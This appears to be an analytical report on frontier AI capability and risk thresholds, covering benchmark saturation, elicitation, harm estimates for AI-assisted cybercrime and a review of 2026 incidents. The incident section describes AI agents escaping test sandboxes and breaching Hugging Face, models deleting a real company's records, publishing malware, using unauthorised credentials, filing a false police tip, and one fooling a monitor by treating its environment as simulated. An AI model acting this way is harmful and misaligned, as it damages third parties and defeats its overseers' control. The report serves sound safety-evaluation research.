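A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, have reached about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues excluded it from their proposal. Replacing a saturated test lets evaluators measure improvement again, but it interrupts the record of how quickly models were improving.

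Scores can also vary a lot between versions of a test. The best reported result on the full CyberGym benchmark, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, was about 20%. On a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The tasks, software and models all differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress. A threshold of 50% on CyberGym would have to specify the version and set-up to be meaningful.

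Low scores may also result from weak *elicitation*, which is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or letting it work longer. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, using its highest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the results of one round as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

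Small differences in elicitation can have large effects on a long task. In a simplified version of the 32-step attack, a model needs to succeed at every step and has the same chance each time:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Suppose poor tools lower a model's success rate at each step of an attack from 95% to 90%. The model would then complete about one attack in 29 instead of one in five, and it would fail ten attempts in a row about 70% of the time. An evaluator could run the test correctly, report zero successes and conclude that the model was far from the threshold, even though an attacker with better tools would succeed fairly often.

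Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own evaluators do. Developers can test more conservatively, but they can't know what methods attackers will discover after release. Low scores also call for caution because frontier models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

When elicitation is weak, a success is more informative than a failure. A model that completes a well-designed task can do it under those conditions, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the help it received. Failure can be the more informative result, as it seemed to be in quick biology tests, only if the evaluators have made a serious effort to get the model to pass.

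### Two years of AI progress in one

Developers can judge how much a model speeds up AI research from their own work as well as from test results. Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into using AI for this research than it does. But it is hard to tell how much faster progress has become and how much of the change is due to AI.

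Anthropic's threshold is reached if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, to two normal years' worth of progress in one year, for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute. Suppose developers normally use three times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. To double its rate of progress, a company would have to fit two years of growth into one, an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because progress also depends on compute and other resources.

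Anthropic initially compared progress with the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI. In July 2026 it added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had observed over at least three model generations without such a contribution. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both rates.

The change matters if AI speeds research up while something else slows it down. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would have cut that to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth, but it is no faster than before the shortage. This could count as a doubling under the earlier wording but does not under the July wording.

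Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI makes AI progress faster and faster. If progress is steady or slowing, there may be little reason to expect that. Anthropic also now requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas it previously required only that the trend could do so. The new threshold is more precise, but it might not flag a company whose research depends heavily on AI. If the chip shortage in the example suddenly ended, progress could accelerate before the company had treated the threshold as crossed.

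The cause of any speedup is also hard to establish. METR and Tadepalli disagree widely about how much of Anthropic's recent speedup came from AI. A disagreement that large could lead people who agree on how fast progress was to disagree on whether a doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation.

#### Looking for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring the speed first and leaving the cause for separate study. They would use an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, such as the one Epoch AI maintains. The rate of progress between two of a company's leading models is:

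rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between the models

A model would cross the threshold if this rate was at least five times the company's earlier trend for at least three months. The earlier trend has to come from a fixed period. If evaluators kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and they might never detect a fivefold increase.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's upper threshold for AI research. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, progress at five times the normal speed would amount to 15 months of normal progress in that time, or 12 extra months. Anthropic's doubling also produces 12 extra months, but over a full year. Google gives no number for "substantially accelerating", so its wording is compatible with either threshold.

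Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using an index from Anthropic that differs from Epoch AI's:

| Models compared | Change in score | Days between them | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Progress was therefore about 2.7 times the baseline rate, well short of five times but more than double, the speed at which Anthropic's own threshold starts to matter. At that pace, the 134 days produced only about seven extra months of progress, compared with the 12 that a full year at double speed would produce. Anthropic's policy also covers a doubling that the company only expects, so whether the threshold had been crossed would depend on whether Anthropic thought the pace would last and on why it had increased.

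The ratio is a rough estimate because the researchers read the scores from a chart and their baseline for this example uses only two models. An error of one point in each score could put the ratio anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. Neither problem brings the ratio near five, but both matter for a threshold of two.

A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so the date it finished training the model would be a better basis than the release date. A surge in compute could raise the scores without any contribution from AI researchers. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually rapid progress calls for more caution whatever caused it, because other dangerous abilities would probably arrive sooner too.

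However, their rule detects acceleration only after it has happened, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. By the time the rule detects three months of progress at five times the normal speed, developers have already made 15 months' worth of normal progress, and they can use the new model to go faster still.

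## Does crossing a capability threshold mean that expected harm has risen?

When a company finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it learns more about what the model can do, but it still doesn't know how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on who can use the model, how many people try to cause harm with it, how defenders respond and what attackers could already do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one setting and an intolerable one in another.

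Expected harm combines these factors:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference between expected harm with the model and without it. In the invented example below, each successful attack does $1 million of damage.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million | – |
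| Existing attackers use the model | 1,000 | 15% | $150 million | $50 million |
| New attackers join them | 2,000 | 15% | $300 million | $200 million |
| Defenders also improve | 2,000 | 5% | $100 million | None |

The model has the same abilities in the last three rows, so it would score the same on a capability test in each.

### A dollar figure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a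 lower bound.

They divide the $500 billion among ten attack pathways and estimate, for each one, how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those attempts would succeed.

| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Success rate without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
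| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
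| Unknown flaws in well-defended systems | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Attacks on a national scale | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01 billion |

For phishing, a 20% increase means 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of them succeed and each success costs $10,000, they add $19.2 billion. The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model.

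Only the two 60% success rates come from the model's results on the cyber range. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the researchers would remove those two pathways, and the total would still be $49.9 billion. At GPT-5.5's completion rate, the total would be $55.9 billion. By these figures, a model below their proposed cyber threshold could still add nearly $50 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping people commit ordinary fraud. Crossing the threshold at GPT-5.5's level would raise that by only about 12%.

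Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this, and they base their threshold on models going from completing no attacks to completing some, rather than on the dollar figures. They regard that shift as a real change in what models can do.

### How release conditions change the figure

A *release condition* specifies who can use a model and how. Anterola and colleagues assign each one a multiplier, setting public access through the developer's own service at 1.

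| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They build the multiplier from five quantities:

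exposure = access × capability retained × volume allowed × chance of avoiding detection + leakage

Leakage covers routes such as theft of the model. The multiplier for vetted customers is lowest when the attackers are unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest when they are state agencies, which can pose as legitimate businesses.

The formula can also be turned around to find how much exposure a company could allow. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point for acceptable harm, which gives:

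maximum exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Safeguards would therefore have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates. The researchers call this an audit target because nobody has shown that any company's safeguards achieve it. The target depends on the baseline annual cost of cybercrime. If that cost is $100 billion, the maximum exposure is about 7%, and if it is $1 trillion, the maximum is about 0.7%.

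Releasing the model only to vetted customers appears to meet the target comfortably, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that attacks on large firms keep 0.9% of the exposure they would have with public access. If the true figure were 5%, perhaps because criminals could buy access through front companies, the total would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion. An auditor would need to know how often such criminals get through, and that data may not be public.

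### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They also adjusted the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so the prominence of ordinary fraud is an assumption. They did not carry the uncertainty in each input through to the total, and they warn against using the numbers for release decisions without independent validation.

The two estimates of the success rate against large firms differ by a factor of about seven. The cyber range gives 60%, while multiplying the estimated success rates for each phase of an attack gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm on those two pathways from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Neither rate comes from real attacks carried out with the model.

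The calculation also applies the higher AI-assisted success rates only to the extra attempts, but existing attackers could use the model too. If those on the first six pathways did so and reached the same success rates, the total added harm would be about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this, but their main figure does not include it.

Companies can also use AI to reduce harm, by filtering messages and finding flaws before attackers do. The main figure does not include this benefit. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the four most common types of attack, and to about $18 billion if it prevented all of that harm. The researchers conclude that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion in any of these cases, but this still depends on their figures for attacks on large firms.

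The choice of $1 billion is harder to defend. It comes from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare this with an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. Nearly two million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each would cause almost $20 billion in damage, but no single attack would come near the law's threshold.

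Their inputs give a very different result for single incidents. Only the last two pathways average more than $1 billion in harm per attack, and the calculation adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year on them, or one every 380 years. It also adds about one successful attack through a software supplier every three years. Those attacks average $500 million in harm, so some could also exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference. An annual limit on total harm may well be a good idea, but lawmakers would have to choose the figure for that purpose.

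### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but stopped before reaching a total. Cybercrime leaves records of attacks and losses that researchers can use to correct a poor estimate. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been effectively no recent successes, nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical.

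The absence of attacks only loosely limits how common they can be. If the true rate were one successful attack every ten years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. A model could double such a small risk and no one could detect the change from the record.

The researchers also lacked a biological equivalent of the cyber range. They wanted a test that models had not already mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole process from planning to release. None of the biological tests meets all three criteria.

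They did set out how a calculation would work. An attacker has to get through a series of stages, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

chance of success = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

Each p is the chance of completing one stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Language models help most with information, while several stages depend on materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues therefore argue that large gains in planning may not raise the overall chance of success by much.

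The difficult stages of an attack keep its absolute chance of success low, but they don't reduce the proportional increase that comes from help at another stage. If a model raises success at one stage from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the whole attack becomes four times as likely to succeed. Its chance might rise from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000, which is still small, but expected casualties also quadruple.

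Alternative routes weaken the protection further. If an attacker could obtain materials in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%, so treating acquisition as a single 10% obstacle would understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues also expect automated laboratories and specialised biological software to make the practical stages easier, so even a good estimate would need frequent revision.

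### Asking experts to fill the gaps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a more systematic way to choose the inputs. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of realistic scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
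3. Estimate those factors without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose measurements of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system could complete benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of total harm.

The fifth step makes the link between capability and harm explicit. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI could solve. They give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible harm.

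*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk in nine scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors in the estimates consistently mattered most. This is a problem for capability thresholds that consider only whether an attack succeeds, because they leave out the other factors, and changes in the factors multiply. If AI raised all four by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high.

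Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

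A few very high values also pulled the experts' average estimate of total harm above the middle half of the distribution. If eight of nine experts think harm will double and the ninth thinks it will rise fiftyfold, the average is more than a sevenfold increase, which none of them predicted. Discarding the ninth answer would be wrong because expected harm has to include unlikely disasters, but keeping it makes the result depend heavily on one person.

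For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare human and simulated experts, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce risk, the simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages, so some of the apparent reduction in risk may come from the method.

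Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out defenders' responses and note that rare, extremely damaging attacks need separate treatment. Their scale also stops at perfect scores on two benchmarks, one of which, Cybench, is now saturated.

#### Updating the estimate

Both groups favour Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each point represents something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written phishing messages, and each link shows how one uncertain thing affects another.

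In a simple invented network, evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a model writes expert-level phishing messages. Such messages fool 6% of recipients, and weaker ones fool 2%. The expected success rate is:

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 2% = 4.4%

If a new test raises the 60% to 90%, the expected rate becomes 5.6%. If email providers then introduce a filter that stops half the messages, the expected rate falls to 2.8%. The rate can fall even as evidence of the model's ability grows, and a capability threshold cannot reflect that.

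Jackson and colleagues see this kind of updating as the main advantage over company thresholds, under which a model counts as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. Murray and colleagues use a simpler network, which covers a single year and leaves out some connections. For example, it does not allow for more people attempting an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed.

But a network doesn't solve the shortage of data. Jackson and colleagues illustrate theirs with phishing but do not propose a numerical threshold. They warn that security companies' reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate some threats to increase sales. They suggest testing whether a network would have predicted known incidents from the information available beforehand. Until someone does that, a detailed network may look more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

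### Added harm compared with what?

*Marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists, depends on the chosen baseline. According to Anterola and colleagues' figures, public access to a model like Mythos adds $67.9 billion of harm a year compared with a world without AI, but $12 billion compared with a world where the public already has a model like GPT-5.5. Using the second baseline would raise the highest acceptable exposure under a $1 billion limit from 1.5% to about 8%.

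The larger figure overstates how much harm one release adds. If attackers can already get most of the same help elsewhere, withholding the new model won't prevent most of the harm. A company deciding whether to release it has good reason to consider the remaining $12 billion.

But if every company compares its new model with existing ones, the total risk can keep rising without any model exceeding the limit. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 15% to current risk, and each release adds 10%. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high, although every model passed. Jackson and colleagues, citing work by Alaga and Chen, warn that such comparisons can gradually normalise intolerable risks. They criticise companies for comparing new models with earlier AI systems instead of with human abilities or tools that don't use AI.

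If two companies each offer a model that gives attackers the same help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would make no difference. Yet the two models together could be responsible for all of the added harm.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* generally favours assessing marginal rather than total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so whose. It also considers whether the baseline should include models that competitors are likely to release. If it did, each company could behave recklessly because it expected the others to. OpenAI's framework already has a clause that takes competitors into account.

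A fixed baseline without AI is better for tracking how much danger AI has added overall, and a current baseline is better for judging what one release would change. Companies could report both. If they report only increases over the current baseline, a series of small increases may add up to a large one that the reports don't show. The no-AI baseline will become harder to estimate, though, as attackers use AI more and fewer recent incidents show what would have happened without it.

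### Should risk thresholds replace capability thresholds?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives several reasons to set limits on harm directly. A risk threshold concerns the effect on society. It can use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets companies find their own ways to reduce risk as technology changes.

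The main argument against a strict limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. A limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and with this much uncertainty they could do so without making an obvious error. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, changing a single multiplier can move the estimate for the release to vetted customers across the $1 billion mark.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and older industries disagree on that. In one survey of industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

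*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* therefore treats risk thresholds mainly as a guide to setting capability thresholds, but adds that they could also inform release decisions directly, alongside other considerations. For example, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator when estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

The two pathways for attacks on large firms show how a risk threshold could help set a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues assume 7,500 extra attempts a year on these pathways, with $4 million of harm per success:

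added harm = 7,500 × $4 million × success rate = $30 billion × success rate

Keeping this below $1 billion with public access would require a success rate below about 3.3%. To show that with 95% confidence, evaluators would need roughly 90 failed attempts in a row, many more than the ten they usually ran. Unlike a phrase such as "reasonably hardened targets", the calculation gives them a success rate to test against and a reason to run more attempts.

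The same calculation shows why the risk threshold should not determine decisions alone. If global cybercrime costs $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the permitted success rate rises to about 17%, and if it costs $1 trillion, the rate falls to 1.7%. That range is useful for discussing where to set a capability threshold but far too wide for an automatic rule. The recommendation to use risk estimates as only one input to decisions seems right for now, although it makes it easy for companies to ignore estimates they dislike.

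*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates became more reliable. Estimates are most likely to improve for cyber risk, because people can compare predictions with recorded losses. Murray and colleagues note that if experts predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage stayed the same, the estimate would clearly need revision. Smaller errors would be harder to find. The $67.9 billion is about 14% of the assumed $500 billion baseline, and the uncertainty about that baseline spans a factor of ten, so harm on that scale could easily go unnoticed.

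## Did the metrics give warning of the incidents of 2026?

There is still little recorded harm from AI, but in 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. These cases allow a first, rough test of whether the metrics predict real incidents.

In the table, *warning* means a published metric flagged the danger in advance. *Miss* means the company's framework covered the danger, but nothing the company published flagged the model. *Neither* means no threshold covered what happened.

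| Date in 2026 | Model | Published metrics beforehand | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber category with no defined threshold | Broke into outside systems during a test | Neither |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | No cyber threshold | Anthropic restricted access because of its hacking ability | Neither, though tests gave warning |
| Disclosed 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | No cyber threshold | Three intrusions during tests | Neither |
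| July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No relevant threshold | Sent police a false tip | Neither |
| 8–13 July | Internal OpenAI research model | No published rating | Led a break-in at Hugging Face | Miss |
| 8–13 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical, for cyber | Played a smaller part in the break-in | Partial warning |
| 7 August | Astra | Possibly Critical for cyber; confirmed 1 September | OpenAI tightened its safeguards | Warning, so far unconfirmed by events |

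### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, also took part.

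OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day after the escape. It rated Sol High for cyber but not Critical, because in tests the model could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. The High rating did warn of Sol's abilities. After the breach, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the skills models had shown in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks carry over to real systems, which is good evidence that such tests measure real-world ability. But the safeguards OpenAI attached to the High rating were mainly for release, and OpenAI had turned many of them off to measure the models' full abilities.

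It is less clear whether OpenAI was wrong to rule out Critical. In its incident report, OpenAI describes the targets as "hardened production environments", close to the wording of the Critical threshold. But Sol's agents partly relied on methods and credentials that other agents had found, so the breach doesn't show that Sol could have done the same alone.

The breach also involved far more agents than a typical test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance of at least one success would be about 5% with ten independent attempts and about 97% with 700. One success is enough if the agents share their discoveries.

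The metrics failed more clearly to give warning in the case of the research model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Frameworks exist to prevent this mistake, in which a low estimate of capability leads to weak protection. Outsiders could not have noticed the mistake because OpenAI had published no rating for the model.

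OpenAI did have other signs of trouble. Agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They fixed the flaws they knew of before restarting cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that some early signals could have led to a faster response. These signals came from security logs and staff observations, and no capability threshold depended on them.

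### Anthropic had no cyber threshold to cross

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three intrusions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

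Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Mythos 5 published malware that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

In an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but wrote that the threshold was "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the category in February without settling the question.

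A low test score would not have been reassuring either. The released version of Opus 4.6 never completed the 32-step simulated attack, yet an early version had already broken into real systems. Taking over a whole corporate network may be harder than getting into one poorly protected system.

In April, two months after dropping the category, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Capability testing therefore gave a useful warning, and Anthropic acted on it even without a threshold.

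In July, Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Filling in a web form takes no dangerous capability, and the frameworks are meant for much more serious harm. A compute or capability threshold low enough to include Haiku 4.5 would also flag many harmless models.

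### Test set-up and model behaviour

The intrusions depended on more than hacking skill:

chance of intrusion = chance of a way out × chance the model takes it × chance it succeeds

A capability threshold mainly concerns the chance that a model succeeds at what it attempts. Whether the model can get out of a test environment depends on how that environment is set up, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Incidents can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

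Whether a model uses the way out depends partly on its task and instructions. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when they had longer to work. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut attempts to compromise other systems to less than 1% of the original rate. The models' training compute and underlying abilities were the same in both conditions.

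More capable models can also behave better. OpenAI later built a test based on the breach and found that Sol, without its production safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs. Astra is the better hacker but never did so. Astra is the more dangerous model judged by capability, especially if criminals get hold of it, but Sol looks more likely to cause an accident in a test like this one.

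Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident gave a similar result. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both companies designed these tests after the incidents, so the results don't show that anyone could have predicted the incidents. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do outside a simulation.

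Sol's system card came closest to a published warning about behaviour. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, and in one example it used credentials that the user had not authorised. OpenAI described the overall rate as low, and its cyber thresholds did not account for this tendency. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the behaviour behind its intrusions, but its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

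Such passages are easy to overrate in hindsight, because a system card describes many faults and most never lead to an incident. To count as a forecast, a passage would have to specify what might happen, in what setting and how often.

The cases provide almost no test of training compute as a measure of risk. OpenAI describes its research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol, but the research model did far more of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain some of the difference. A compute limit would probably have flagged both, along with dozens of models that have caused no known incident. Such a limit is meant to select models for closer testing, and these models caused harm while their developers were already testing them.

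### When a company acts on a warning

Astra is the clearest example of a threshold working as intended. After warning on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, OpenAI gathered much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test based on known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 recent ones, and it did far better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

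This warning was not independent of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI issued it 17 days after disclosing the breach, when it had good reason to be cautious. Another model in Astra's family had also gained control of some of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, after previously monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. If Astra never causes serious harm, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been as dangerous as OpenAI feared.

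Public records don't show which of these explanations is correct. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the breach as an incident, while its *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) classifies Astra as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Astra would have received that label whether the alarm was false or OpenAI had prevented a disaster.

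Good safeguards can make a good threshold look useless. In an invented example, models that cross the threshold would, without safeguards, be four times as likely to cause an incident as models that don't, but the safeguards it triggers prevent 90% of those incidents. Models above the threshold then cause incidents only 40% as often as models below it.

| | Models | Incidents without extra safeguards | Incidents that happen |
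|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| Did not cross it | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who looked only at the final column would conclude that the threshold picks out the safer models. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how much the safeguards prevented:

incidents without safeguards = observed incidents ÷ (1 − share prevented)

With safeguards preventing 90% of incidents, the four observed incidents imply that there would have been 40 without safeguards. If researchers wrongly believed that the safeguards prevented only half, they would estimate eight and still think that the flagged models were safer.

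Companies can estimate what share of incidents their current safeguards would prevent by running past incidents through them. Anthropic found that one set of filters would have blocked all three of the intrusions it studied in depth. But with only three cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true blocking rate extends down to 29%. A separate monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

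Another way to validate a threshold is to test models without the safeguards that could hide the danger. The 2026 intrusions happened in tests of this kind. They show how models can behave without safeguards, but they are poor evidence about products that have them. They also show that such testing can cause harm.

### Too few incidents, mostly found by the companies

There are too few cases to establish how often the metrics fail to give warning. Even if a threshold had flagged four out of five models that later caused incidents, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 28% to 99%. The cases are also related. Anthropic's four intrusions involved one partner's exercises and similar configuration errors, so they provide less evidence than four independent events would.

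Most of the known harm was also minor compared with the harm the frameworks are meant to prevent. The attackers at Hugging Face took some private data and code, but nobody has linked any of these incidents to deaths or billion-dollar losses. A metric might predict small intrusions well and catastrophes badly, or the reverse.

The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR and Redwood reviewed only the period 7–13 July, which leaves out most of the earlier signs. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, which matters because instructions can change behaviour so much.

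A company that searches harder will find more incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January intrusion, which it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Developers that search less thoroughly may record fewer incidents without having safer models.

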